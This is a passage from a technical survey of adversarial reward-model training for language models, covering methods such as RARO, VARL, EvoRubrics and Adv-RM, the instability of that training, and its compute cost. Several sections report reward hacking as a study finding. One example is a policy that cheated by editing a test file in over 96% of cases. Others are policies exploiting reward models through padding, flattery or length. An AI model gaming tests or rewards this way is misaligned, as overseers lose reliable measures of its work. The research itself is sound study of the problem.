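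3. The critic judges a second set of pairs, half of them from earlier in training. It earns 1 for naming the expert's answer and, on the maths tasks, 0.55 for a tie. A single GRPO update then trains the shared model on both roles.

With these values, the critic does best to declare a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. The two roles' rewards total 1.15 for a tie and 1 for any other verdict, so the game is not zero-sum. If the critic cannot tell the policy's answers from the expert's, the policy receives a steady 0.6 instead of a reward that depends on random guesses. On poetry, the critic receives 0.5 for a tie, so declaring one is never better than guessing.

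The critic's standards can change freely, and its only fixed reference is the expert's answer, which it sees beside the policy's. On DeepMath, a collection of maths problems, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter policy fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic judged answers one at a time, and to 38.6% when the critic could not declare a tie. Each figure has a standard error of 1.9 points, so these differences are suggestive at best.

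All the policies are Qwen2.5 models. In Countdown, the policy must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. For poetry, the experts are published poets, and the table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the poet's. For the other two tasks, the table gives accuracy.

| Task | Policy size | Start | Imitation | Best other method without an answer key | RARO | Answer key |
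|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| | 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| | 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 1.5B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.8% | 7.8% | – |
| | 3B | 0.0% | 2.3% | 6.6% | 17.2% | – |
| | 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

Three rounds of DPO, with the expert's answer preferred to the policy's, reached only 36.9% on DeepMath with the largest policy. DPO used the same demonstrations as RARO and the same assumption about which answer was better, so this is some of the clearest evidence for a separate critic. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the expert answers contained no reasoning, so DPO and imitation trained the policy on bare answers. The best alternative on DeepMath rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer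 more probable, and RARO still beat it by 8.2 points with the largest policy.

RARO's maths results also provide little evidence about tasks without checkable answers. In DeepMath problems, the expert's answer works much like an answer key, because when the policy finds the correct final answer, its answer matches the expert's and the critic has almost nothing to distinguish.

### Multiplying by a test of correctness

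Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, start from the opposite problem. Reinforcement learning with a correctness test produces accurate responses, but they may be unlike anything a person would write. Their method, VARL, trains the policy on the product of two rewards:

$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}[y \text{ passes the test}] \cdot D(x, \phi(y))$$

Here $\phi$ extracts the features that should look human, and $D$ is the estimated probability that they come from a demonstration. The adversary can reduce the reward for a correct response but cannot raise the reward for an incorrect one above zero. The only policy responses it trains on are those that pass the test, so it cannot distinguish them from demonstrations just by detecting wrong answers.

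The researchers compared VARL with training on the test alone in three tasks. In the bug-fixing task, a 7-billion-parameter policy learned from 22,000 human corrections to Python programs. VARL raised its accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on the test alone did. VARL's corrections were about as small as the human ones, while the policy trained on the test alone tended to rewrite whole programs.

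For short stories, the adversary was a language model that compared each story with a human one. It read summaries because, when it had the full text, it relied heavily on length and training became unstable. An 8-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as judged by a different model, GPT-5.5. Training without the adversary scored slightly higher, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

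The third task, Countdown-Code, had a deliberate flaw that let the policy pass by editing the test file. VARL raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, and the policy cheated in about 1% of cases. Without the adversary, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at all three KL weights tried, including zero. The KL penalty did little to prevent cheating because a cheating response can reuse most of the text of an honest one.

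This last result is better than the theory predicts. One in ten demonstrations also contained cheating. If the policy cheats only 1% of the time, the formula for $D^*$ gives a cheating response a score of $0.10/(0.10+0.01)$, or 0.91, and an honest one 0.48. An ideal adversary would therefore push the policy back towards cheating 10% of the time. The real adversary apparently learned a cruder rule. Damani and colleagues suggest that cheating became common early in training and the adversary learned to treat it as a sign that a response came from the policy. A developer shouldn't count on getting the same result with other flawed demonstrations.

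### Training the rubric

An adversary can also change the scoring criteria without comparing responses to demonstrations. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a *rubric generator* to write rubrics, which are weighted lists of criteria, for each question. In each step, the policy writes four answers and the generator writes four rubrics. A separate language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, decides which criteria each answer meets. The policy's reward is its average score across the rubrics.

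The generator earns reward in four equal parts:

- how widely its rubric spreads the scores of the four answers;
- how much its criteria differ from one another;
- how closely the rubric resembles one that the dataset already provides;
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to the dataset's rubric, when the policy revises them using the generated one.

The generator is rewarded for separating answers, not for lowering all their scores, so this is only loosely a min-max game. It may change the criteria and their weights, but the last two parts of its reward tie it to the dataset's rubrics. To test training without those rubrics, Ding and colleagues rewarded improvement under the generator's own rubric instead. The results below are for a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on medical questions. The two medical columns give the percentage of available points, and the last column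 gives the percentage of instructions followed completely.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine | FollowBench (general instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 22.5 | 56.0 | 47.8 |
| Fixed rubrics from the dataset | 27.8 | 42.2 | 32.5 |
| EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 | 53.9 |
| EvoRubrics without the dataset's rubrics | 34.0 | 41.7 | 34.5 |

Without the dataset's rubrics, the policy kept most of its gain on HealthBench, the source of its training questions, but scored well below the starting policy on the other two tests. The dataset's rubrics therefore mattered most for questions unlike those in training.

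Ding and colleagues also froze the generator while the policy trained. The policy did better than with fixed rubrics but worse than when the generator kept learning, which supports continuing to update the generator. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* lacks this kind of control. However, each result comes from a single run, and the gain on HealthBench Hard was smaller for an 8-billion-parameter policy, which scored 42.3 compared with 38.3 under fixed rubrics.

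### Going beyond the expert

Even when the critic compares answers side by side, the policy is still penalized for being better than the expert. Suppose that RARO's policy improves until its answer is better than the expert's on 80% of questions, and that the critic can always tell which answer is better. The critic's average reward is 0.2 if it labels the better answer as the expert's, 0.55 if it declares a tie, and 0.8 if it labels the worse answer as the expert's. Training would therefore teach the critic to label the worse answer as the expert's, and the policy would get no reward on the questions where it had surpassed the expert.

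No experiment with RARO has reached that point. In Countdown, the policy could at most match the expert, whose answers are all correct because the researchers discarded puzzles that GPT-5 could not solve. In poetry, the largest policy won only 25.0% of its comparisons with the poets. Using the critic to select the best of 16 answers raised that policy's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%, but its poetry win rate did not change. With 256 test poems, a gain of a few points could have gone unnoticed. Still, the critic seems much better at finding a correct answer than at finding a poem that beats the expert's.

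A correctness test helps only if it affects how the adversary labels responses. In VARL, the test decides which responses can earn a reward, but the adversary still separates people from the policy. A correct program that no person would write earns almost nothing, just like an incorrect one. Damani and colleagues show that, against an ideal adversary, the average reward is

$$\text{pass rate} \times \left(\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\Delta}{4}\right)$$

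where $\Delta$ runs from 0, when the features of the policy's correct responses match the human ones exactly, to 2, when they have nothing in common. A policy that passes 90% of tests with $\Delta = 1$ earns 0.225, while one that passes 60% with $\Delta = 0$ earns 0.30. The policy can become more accurate than people, but only if it stays close to them in the features that the adversary checks. The paper's introduction mentions superhuman performance in some cases. In the one task with a direct comparison against people, story writing, the policy lost 78% of the time.

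R-AIRL and Cooper reduce the problem more directly, because a policy response with the right final answer becomes a positive example even if its reasoning looks nothing like the expert's. But if the expert's answer is wrong, R-AIRL treats a correct policy response as a negative example, and Cooper does the same if its reference answer is wrong.

Researchers could directly test whether the policy can become more accurate than the expert by using demonstrations from an expert that is often wrong, on problems with a hidden answer key. For open-ended writing, which has no answer key, developers could use demonstrations until the policy approaches the expert's level, then have people compare the policy's writing with the expert's.

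## Recognising and preventing unstable training

When a developer trains one model on a fixed loss, a falling loss means progress. In a min-max game, the policy's reward can rise because its answers improved or because the reward model got worse at judging them. PET and RPO mostly avoid this problem by training one model at a time. Developers who update both models need evidence besides the policy's reward that training is working.

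### Two models that circle each other

Suppose the reward model can change only $x$, the credit it gives for length, and the policy can change only $y$, how much longer its responses are than the baseline responses. The score gap is then $f = xy$, which the reward model lowers and the policy raises. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where length earns nothing and the responses are as long as the baseline's. With gradient steps of size $s$, the updates are

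$$x_{t+1} = x_t - s\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + s\,x_t$$

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this game to explain why GAN training often oscillates. If both players move simultaneously with step size $s$, each step multiplies their squared distance from equilibrium by $1 + s^2$. With a step size of 0.1, that factor is 1.01, so after 100 steps the squared distance has grown 2.7-fold and the distance itself about 1.64-fold.

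The result changes if the players alternate, so that the policy responds to $x_{t+1}$ instead of $x_t$. Starting from $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, the quantity $x^2 + y^2 - 0.1xy$ then stays constant, and the players circle the equilibrium at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03, completing a lap about every 63 steps. In each lap, responses grow longer while the reward model rewards length, the reward model starts to penalise length, responses shrink below the baseline's length, and the reward model starts to reward length again.

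*Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) extends the contrast to every unconstrained game that is linear in each player's choice. Simultaneous steps diverge at any step size, while alternating steps stay bounded if small enough. RARO updates the policy and critic in a single step, which is riskier in these simple games.

Cycling shows up as repeated swings in both players' rewards and in output traits such as length. These swings don't prove that training has failed. When Cai and colleagues trained RARO's largest policy on poetry, both players' rewards oscillated, as did the reward on held-out prompts, but the held-out reward still trended upwards. They leave open whether the swings were harmful or reflected several equally good styles of poem.

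### Penalties that make the steps converge

A penalty on each player's distance from a fixed point damps the cycle:

$$f = xy + \frac{\mu}{2}x^2 - \frac{\mu}{2}y^2$$

Simultaneous steps now multiply the squared distance by $(1 - s\mu)^2 + s^2$. With $s = 0.1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, the factor is 0.9125, and 100 steps shrink the distance to about 1% of its original value. If $\mu$ is below about 0.05, the penalty is too weak to stop the outward drift.

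The penalties can also move the equilibrium. Here they don't, because they pull both players towards zero, where the equilibrium already was. In the game $(x-1)(y-1)$, whose equilibrium is $x = y = 1$, the same penalties would make the players settle at $x = 1.2$ and $y = 0.4$. Penalising only $x$ would leave $x$ at 1 and shift $y$ to 0.5.

*Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version for games with bounded choices and a payoff that is linear in each player's choice. The penalised player's solution remains exact if the penalty is below a threshold that depends on the game. A developer who cares mainly about the final policy would therefore penalise the policy.

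The language-model objective already restrains both players through a KL penalty on the policy and a preference loss on the reward model. But the preference loss damps only the score differences that the comparisons cover. Neural networks also make the game nonlinear, so these convergence proofs do not apply directly. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) pursues the same goal for games between two policies, with a method meant to bring the final policy to the equilibrium of the original game rather than that of a penalised one.

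Gidel and colleagues discuss two other remedies, one of which is averaging. It works for alternating steps because the players circle the equilibrium. In the example, the average position over 100 steps is about 0.19 from the equilibrium. However, averaging policies exactly would require storing every version, and averaging their weights instead gives a different policy. SPAC's guarantee has this practical drawback because it applies to the mixture of policies from all rounds.

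The other remedy, extrapolation, takes a trial step, computes the gradient there and applies it from the original position. In the example, it shrinks the distance by 39% over 100 steps. It doubles the number of gradient computations unless the developer reuses the gradient from the previous trial step. Abe and colleagues warn that such methods can stop converging when the gradients are noisy estimates, as they are in language-model training.

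### Forgetting an old exploit

A reward model that trains only on the latest samples can produce a similar cycle. Suppose human comparisons slightly favour both padding and flattery, so the preference loss alone would give each a score of +1. If either habit fills the latest samples, the adversarial term lowers its score by 2.

| Round | Policy's habit | Padding score after the update | Flattery score after the update |
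|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Padding | −1 | +1 |
| 2 | Flattery | +1 | −1 |
| 3 | Padding | −1 | +1 |

Once padding disappears from the samples, only the preference loss affects padding's score, which returns to +1. The policy can then exploit padding again. If half the samples in round 2 came from round 1, each habit would lose 1 point instead. Both would score 0, and the policy would gain nothing by switching between them.

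Cai and colleagues saw this happen in RARO, where the policy cycled through a fixed set of strategies that fooled the critic. They therefore draw half the critic's pairs from a *replay buffer* of all earlier policy answers, while the policy trains only on new ones. Without the buffer, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, the largest drop from removing any one component. The difference is probably real, since it is a little over two standard errors, but it comes from one run of each version.

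Old samples can also distort the reward. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies a student model that learns to imitate a teacher from the teacher's text alone. It shows that the learned reward depends on which student responses the reward model trains against. Suppose the expert and the current policy each give a response 1% of the time, but earlier policies gave it 19% of the time. With only fresh samples, an ideal reward model gives the response a score of 0.5. If half the policy samples are old, the response makes up 10% of them on average, and its score falls to $0.01/(0.01+0.10)$, or 0.09. The policy would then get less reward for a response it already gives as often as the expert, and might start giving it less often than the expert does.

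Fanconi and colleagues limit this overhead in R-AIRL by keeping only the 50 most recent batches in the buffer. But once an exploit leaves the buffer, the policy can earn high reward from it again. A developer could keep a small, permanent set of the worst exploits alongside a short buffer of recent samples.

### Separating responses by superficial features

A reward model that has to distinguish policy samples from trusted answers can use any difference between them, including formatting or a stock phrase. The preference loss counteracts this because a feature that identifies the source is often a poor predictor of which of two ordinary responses people prefer. The tests in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* show how much the preference loss matters after one round of training.

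| Reward model | Accuracy on human comparisons | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no golden pairs | 63.04% | 0.019 |
| Golden pairs without the preference loss | 56.58% | 0.167 |
| Raw score gap with the preference loss | 63.94% | 0.067 |
| Log-sigmoid golden loss with the preference loss | 66.73% | 0.033 |

Without the preference loss, the reward model was right 57% of the time, only moderately better than guessing. If its calibration error came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 73%.

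With the raw score gap, about three quarters of the accuracy gain from the golden pairs disappeared. The raw gap rewards the model for widening score differences that are already large, which makes the predicted probabilities too extreme. For example, stretching a difference of 1 point to 3 points changes a prediction from 73% to 95% without changing which response ranks higher. Calibration can therefore get much worse while accuracy barely changes.

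The labels also affect how closely the reward tracks correctness. Fanconi and colleagues tested three versions of R-AIRL on grade-school maths with a 3-billion-parameter policy. When they labelled solutions only by source, the correlation between reward and correctness was 0.18. Answer matching raised it to 0.47, and adding the corrupted expert solutions raised it to 0.54. The full set of corruptions also cut the reward's correlation with formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

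In these tests, calibration error was a poor warning sign on its own because it rose even as ranking accuracy (the chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one) improved. Ranking accuracy was 62% with source labels and 85% with answer matching and the full set of corruptions, while calibration error rose from 8% to 31%. A developer should therefore compare calibration only between checkpoints of the same method, and consider it together with ranking accuracy.

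### Restarting the reward model between rounds

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* compares two ways of updating the reward model over three rounds, either continuing from the previous round's weights or restarting from the pretrained language model each time.

| Round | Carried forward: accuracy | Carried forward: calibration error | Restarted: accuracy | Restarted: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
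| 1 | 64.17% | 0.057 | 66.73% | 0.033 |
| 2 | 63.61% | 0.087 | 67.07% | 0.025 |
| 3 | 64.23% | 0.093 | 67.56% | 0.031 |

In round 2, the policy trained with the carried-forward reward model had the highest average test score of all the versions. Training with that reward model then failed in round 3. The policy's score would have given a developer no warning, and the reward model's accuracy was almost flat. But in round 2, the reward model's calibration error was already more than three times that of the restarted model.

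Repeated passes over the same human comparisons are a likely cause, since extra training on them also worsened the ordinary reward model's calibration. A model that carries its weights forward makes another pass every round, while a restarted model makes only one. The researchers did not test this explanation separately.

If a restarted reward model is trained only on the latest samples, earlier exploits may work on it again. The solution is to discard the weights but keep some of the old samples. Adv-RM adds new adversarial pairs to the existing data and then trains from scratch, though its policies got worse when there were too many of these pairs. Restarting suits methods that train in long rounds better than methods that update the reward model at every step, where it would take far too much compute.

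### A reward that rises without better answers

For R-AIRL, Fanconi and colleagues plot the learned reward, the *discriminator accuracy* (how often the reward model classifies its training examples correctly) and the share of held-out problems that the policy solves on its first attempt. If reward rises or discriminator accuracy falls while the share of held-out problems solved stays flat, the policy has learned to exploit the reward model without getting better at the task.

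Discriminator accuracy near 50% is ambiguous. If the labels record only who wrote each response, and both sources supply equally many, the best possible accuracy for a prompt is

$$\frac12 + \frac14\sum_y \big|\pi_E(y\mid x) - \pi(y\mid x)\big|$$

The best possible reward model has 50% accuracy at telling policy responses from expert responses only when the policy matches the expert exactly. A real reward model can also fall to 50% because it is undertrained or no longer detects an exploit it used to detect. Suppose the expert pads 10% of responses and the policy pads 40%. On an equal mix of the two, a rule that attributed padded responses to the policy and all others to the expert would be right 65% of the time, so a reward model with 50% accuracy would be failing to detect an obvious difference.

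To distinguish the cases, one can freeze the policy and train a new reward model on samples from the policy and the expert. If the new model does much better than 50% on held-out prompts, the old one was the problem. R-AIRL's own labels need even more care, because they count matching answers as positive and corrupted expert solutions as negative. A good reward model should still recognise the corrupted solutions even when the policy is as good as the expert.

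Fanconi and colleagues try to keep the reward model ahead of the policy. They train it alone for 250 steps before adversarial training, so that the policy does not start by following nearly random scores. They then update the reward model three times for each policy update over 400 steps of adversarial training. They also clip extreme rewards, but this matters less. With a 3-billion-parameter policy, accuracy on grade-school maths ranged from 52% to 58% across six clipping settings, and the run without clipping reached 58%.

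A reward model trained in advance still needs updates while the policy trains. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains a student against a reward model that separates its responses from a teacher's. In one version, the student imitated the teacher's responses for a warm-up epoch, then trained against a frozen reward model. The student began exploiting that model after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. With continued updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. This is more direct evidence for updating the reward model than *Adversarial Preference Optimization* provides, because both versions use a learned reward model and only one keeps changing it. Skipping the reward model's warm-up did less harm, lowering the two reported scores from 50.8 to 49.0 and from 50.0 to 47.7.

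The number of points at which the reward model scores a response also affects stability. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy on grade-school maths, R-AIRL reached 85.8% when it scored only the last token, 78.8% when it scored 15-token intervals and 38.4% when it scored every token. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that scoring every token amplifies the reward model's mistakes. The effect depends on the policy, since Qwen3-4B reached 89.6% with every token scored and 90.4% with only the last.

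These results come from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy in each run, so stopping earlier would not have prevented the collapse to 38.4%. Choosing checkpoints this way requires known answers to the validation problems, just as R-AIRL's training relies on the expert's final answers. For open-ended writing, a developer would need people, or a judge not used in training, to compare answers on held-out prompts at regular intervals.

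### Excessive pessimism

In the opposite failure, the reward model gives low scores to good responses because they are new, as with the unseen response *c* in the three-response example. Xu and colleagues rely on the preference loss to limit this underestimation. How well this works depends on how many comparisons include the new response.

Suppose people prefer a new response to the baseline in a share $w$ of their comparisons, and that these make up a share $q$ of the data for the prompt. If the policy gives the new response with probability $\pi$ and the baseline response otherwise, the reward model sets the margin $m$ between them so that

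$$\sigma(m) = w - \frac{\pi\eta}{q}$$

The margin reaches zero at $\pi = q(w - \tfrac12)/\eta$, where the policy gains nothing by giving the new response more often. With $w = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, the policy gives the new response only 20% of the time, although people prefer it nine times out of ten. It would always give the new response if $q$ were at least 0.25. The effect should be weaker in a neural network, where comparisons of similar responses also support the new one's score.

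An overly cautious reward model is easy to miss because the reward is steady, the policy stays close to the baseline, and no obvious exploit appears. To detect the problem, a developer can sample responses that the reward model scores poorly and ask people to compare them with the policy's usual answers. If people often prefer the low-scoring responses, the reward model is too cautious.

The most precise remedy is to collect more comparisons of those responses or give the existing ones more weight. Lowering $\eta$ also helps, but it weakens the protection against exploits. A developer can also try a lighter KL penalty. Adding a KL penalty to PET's reward model lowered the PPO policy's win rate, though the difference could be due to chance.

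### Warning signs

| What to log | Pattern | What it suggests | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players' rewards, response length and common habits | Repeated swings, or old habits returning | Cycling or forgetting | Replay some old samples, take smaller steps or strengthen the penalties |
| Accuracy on held-out human comparisons | Falls while the reward model gets better at identifying policy samples | Reliance on superficial features | Give the preference loss more weight, or label by correctness where possible |
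| Calibration error on the same comparisons | Rises each round while accuracy stays flat | Overconfidence from repeated updates | Restart from the base model and keep some old samples |
| Learned reward and independently judged quality | Only the reward rises | Exploitation of the reward model | Return to an earlier checkpoint, update the reward model more often or score fewer tokens |
| Discriminator accuracy | Stays near 50% | Successful imitation or a failing reward model | Train a new reward model on the same samples before deciding |
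| Human judgements of low-scoring new responses | People often prefer them | Excessive pessimism | Collect more comparisons of them, or lower $\eta$ |

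## Checking a reported gain and counting the compute

A policy can raise its training reward by exploiting the reward model's errors, so a reported gain needs a separate measure of quality. Experiments on these methods use five kinds of measures, ranked here by how closely each tracks the quality it is meant to capture.

| Measure | Main weakness | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Known ground truth, such as an answer key or a program that checks the result | Exists only for some tasks | R-AIRL, Cooper, RARO on maths, VARL on code |
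| Synthetic gold reward | Defines quality as one model's score | Adv-RM in simulation, PET on film reviews |
| Human judges | Cost keeps samples small | *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (100 prompts), Adv-RM (attacks only) |
| Language-model judges | Biases of style, and errors on unusual text | PET on summaries, RPO, Adv-RM on real preferences, RARO on poetry |
| Reward models trained on overlapping data | May share errors with the reward model used in training | *Adversarial Preference Optimization* |

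Gold rewards rank above human judges because they are exact within their simulation and need little enough compute to be calculated at every checkpoint. But human judges come first when the claim is that people will prefer the responses. Xu and colleagues' "ground truth" for film reviews is also a gold reward, because a model supplies it.

A simulation can also hide errors that the gold and proxy models share. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real preferences. Adv-RM's simulation used gold and proxy models from the same family, Llama 3.1. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies, which makes shared errors less likely.

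Language-model judges can overestimate or underestimate how often an attack makes a response worse. Bukharin and colleagues also tested an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. When it was used against the Skywork reward model, people judged the altered response worse in 20% of pairs, while DeepSeek-R1 did so in 56% and Llama 405B in 2%. No single correction would fix both judges, so a developer should compare a judge's verdicts with people's on the kind of text being tested.

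Human judgements need larger samples than these papers used. With 100 prompts, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage only if the true win rate is at least about 64%. Detecting a win rate of 55% takes about 780 prompts, and 52.5% takes about 3,100. Many of the gains reported for adversarial training are in this lower range.

### Test models that share training data

The two reward models that scored the policies in *Adversarial Preference Optimization* were trained on all 20,000 comparisons used to train the reward models under test. If those comparisons favour a habit such as apologising, both the training score and the test score can reward it. All of these reward models also started from LLaMA-7B, which is another source of shared errors.

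The overlap could favour the ordinary reward model over the adversarial one, because the ordinary model trained only on the same 20,000 comparisons and so may share more errors with the test models. More generally, the size of any gain is hard to trust because the test models agreed with annotators on only 72% to 73% of held-out pairs. Averaging over thousands of prompts reduces random errors but not shared bias.

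The first test model may also give higher scores to responses that resemble GPT-4's, because its extra training data included GPT4LLM, a dataset built around GPT-4's output, and GPT-4 wrote most of the golden answers. It gave the adversarial policies a larger lead than the second test model did in all six comparisons, although its scores are also more spread out in general. A better test model would use a different pretrained model and preference data from different prompts and annotators.

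### A higher peak or a slower decline

A method can improve the best policy reached during training, or it can keep the policy good for longer, as Adv-RM mostly did. The second benefit matters more when a developer would otherwise have to stop training at a precise time.

Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning gives an estimate. Let $d^*$ be the distance from the reference policy at which the gold reward peaks, with distance again meaning the square root of the KL divergence. Let $t = d/d^*$. Substituting into their formula gives

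$$\frac{R(d)}{R(d^*)} = t\,(1-\log t)$$

| Distance as a multiple of the best distance | Share of the peak gain that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 99.5% |
| 1.5 | 89% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 3 | −30% |

Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so distance, its square root, grows roughly in proportion to steps. In Adv-RM's simulation, ordinary training performed best at 50 steps. If Gao and colleagues' curve of reward against distance held there, a developer who checked the policy every 10 steps would be at most 5 steps from the peak and would lose about 0.5% of the gain. Early stopping would then provide nearly all the benefit of a more durable reward model.

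Choosing the best checkpoint requires a trustworthy measure. On 128 prompts, the size of Adv-RM's held-out set, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 4.4 points. If ten checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest measured win rate would be about 7 points too high. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint makes the comparison less noisy, but a developer should still choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its quality on another.

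Durability is more valuable where no such measure exists, or where a policy must keep training for other reasons. Even then, training steps are a poor way to measure it, because an adversarially trained reward model may just move the policy more slowly, which would delay the decline without preventing it. Policies in the tests by Tamber and colleagues drifted less with the more robust reward model. Plotting gold reward against KL divergence instead of training steps separates the effect of slower movement from that of better scoring.

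Methods without a reward model need the same plot. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold reward for DPO-like methods. It found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic fit. A correction for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not stop overoptimization.

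### What Adv-RM costs

Bukharin and colleagues report that training an 8-billion-parameter reward model takes 4 hours on 8 Nvidia A100 GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. Training a policy takes 12 hours on 16 A100s, or 192 GPU-hours. Ordinary RLHF therefore uses 224 GPU-hours.

Each adversarial round trains an adversary for 192 hours and a new reward model for 32. Two rounds add 448 hours, for a total of 672, three times the ordinary cost. In general,

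$$\text{cost} = R + k\,(A+R) + mP$$

where $R$, $A$ and $P$ are the costs of a reward model, an adversary and a policy run, $k$ is the number of adversarial rounds and $m$ is the number of policies trained on the finished reward model. With one policy, this is $224(1+k)$. With five policies and two rounds, Adv-RM costs 1,440 hours against 992 for ordinary training, or 1.45 times as much. It is therefore better value for a developer who will reuse the reward model.

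The total of 672 hours omits the second reward model that the attack needs, which would add an estimated 32 hours, or 64 if the developer retrains it before the second round. It also omits the search for the adversary's weight $\lambda$. Bukharin and colleagues tried three values, and training a full adversary for each would raise the sampling in one round from 192 hours to 576.

The robust training used by Tamber and colleagues needs no separate adversary, but it does need extra passes over damaged and perturbed text. By a rough estimate, these passes quadruple the compute needed to train the reward model. Based on Adv-RM's compute figures, the whole pipeline would then take 320 hours, 43% more than ordinary RLHF.

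### Estimates for the other methods

For methods without comparable timings, counting passes gives a rough comparison. A pass is one run of a model over a prompt and response. Generating a response takes about one pass of arithmetic, scoring it takes another, and training on it takes about three. The estimates below assume all responses are equally long. They understate the time spent on generation, because a model produces tokens one after another.

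The next table applies this to one round of *Adversarial Preference Optimization* with rejection sampling, in thousands of passes.

| Step | Ordinary | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Generate four samples for each of 20,000 golden answers | – | 80 |
| Train the reward model on 20,000 comparisons | 120 | 120 |
| Train the reward model on 80,000 golden pairs | – | 480 |
| Generate four samples for each of 66,000 policy prompts | 264 | 264 |
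| Score those samples | 264 | 264 |
| Fine-tune the policy on the best ones | 198 | 198 |
| **Estimated total** | **846** | **1,406** |

The adversarial round uses about 1.7 times as much compute as the ordinary one, mainly because of training on the golden pairs. Over three rounds the ratio is about 1.8, since the ordinary method fits its reward model only once. Freezing the adversarial reward model after the first round would cut the three-round total from about 4.2 million passes to 2.9 million. The gain from continued updates must therefore be large enough to justify roughly 1.4 million extra passes, plus whatever is needed to obtain the golden answers.

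PET uses most of its compute to generate and score summaries. Fine-tuning once through 93,000 comparisons with 64 draws per post means generating about 6 million summaries. Each comparison takes an estimated 141 passes: 65 to generate summaries, 64 to score the draws, and 12 to train on the selected summary, the reference summary and the human comparison. Ordinary reward modelling takes 6, so the fine-tuning needs about 23 times as much compute as the original fit. Processing each post once and reusing the result for all its summaries would lower this figure considerably. The base policy never changes, so a developer can also store the summaries and reuse them when trying other settings. The reward model does change, so it must score them again.

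RPO needs no reward model and no new samples. Each comparison takes about 8 passes, 6 to train on the two responses and 2 to compute their probabilities under the reference policy. The developer can compute those probabilities once and store them. RPO uses far less compute than the other methods here, so any method that trains a reward model should have to outperform it.

Methods that update both models throughout training vary more in compute. R-AIRL, from Fanconi and colleagues, uses 1,450 reward-model updates for 400 policy updates, counting the warm-up. RARO, from Cai and colleagues, saves memory by using one language model as both policy and critic. The critic must still write out its reasoning about every policy answer, so if its reasoning is as long as the policy's, the number of generated tokens at least doubles.

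### A fair test of the game

A test of repeated play has to separate the continued updates from the trusted answers and the extra compute that come with them. Five versions of training would do this:

1. An ordinary reward model, frozen during policy training.
2. An ensemble of ordinary reward models, also frozen.
3. A reward model trained once on baseline responses paired with samples from the unchanged starting policy, then frozen.
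4. The full game, with the same baseline responses paired with fresh samples in every round.
5. An ordinary reward model that the developer refits partway through, using a small number of new human comparisons of the policy's samples.

All five versions should start from a policy that has already imitated the baseline responses, so that imitation alone cannot explain a difference between them. Comparing the third version with the first measures what the baseline responses add to the reward model, and comparing the fourth with the third measures what continued updates add.

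The fifth version tests the obvious alternative, in which the policy finds exploits, people judge the resulting responses, and the reward model trains on all the judgements so far. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes this as a game too. If an A100 hour cost $2 and a comparison $1, the money spent on Adv-RM's 448 extra hours would buy about 900 comparisons, close to the number of pairs that Adv-RM adds per round.

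A budget that small would achieve little if it went to more labels of the old kind. Under Aouad and colleagues' scaling law, increasing the number of comparisons from 20,000 to 21,000 raises the best achievable gain by about 0.25%. But their theorem assumes that developers choose the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards. That assumption doesn't hold for labels on responses that the policy has learned to favour, and those labels could help much more.

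Each version should get the same amount of compute, including what is used for tuning. If the game uses as much compute as Adv-RM and its developer tries three KL weights, the total is 1,056 A100 hours. That is enough for three ordinary reward models and five policy runs, ignoring the ensemble's extra scoring. More passes over the same comparisons would be a poor use of that time, since Gao and colleagues found that four times as much data improved the gold reward but making four passes instead of one did not.

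Tamber and colleagues' results show why the KL penalty matters. With ties counted as half a win, the policy trained on their high-strength reward model beat the starting policy 59.0% of the time at a KL weight of 0.02, compared with 56.2% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model. Lowering the weight to 0.01 raised these rates to 60.2% and 58.2%. The ordinary method thus gained 2.0 points from a lighter penalty, most of the 2.8-point gap at 0.02, and a still lighter penalty might have helped further.

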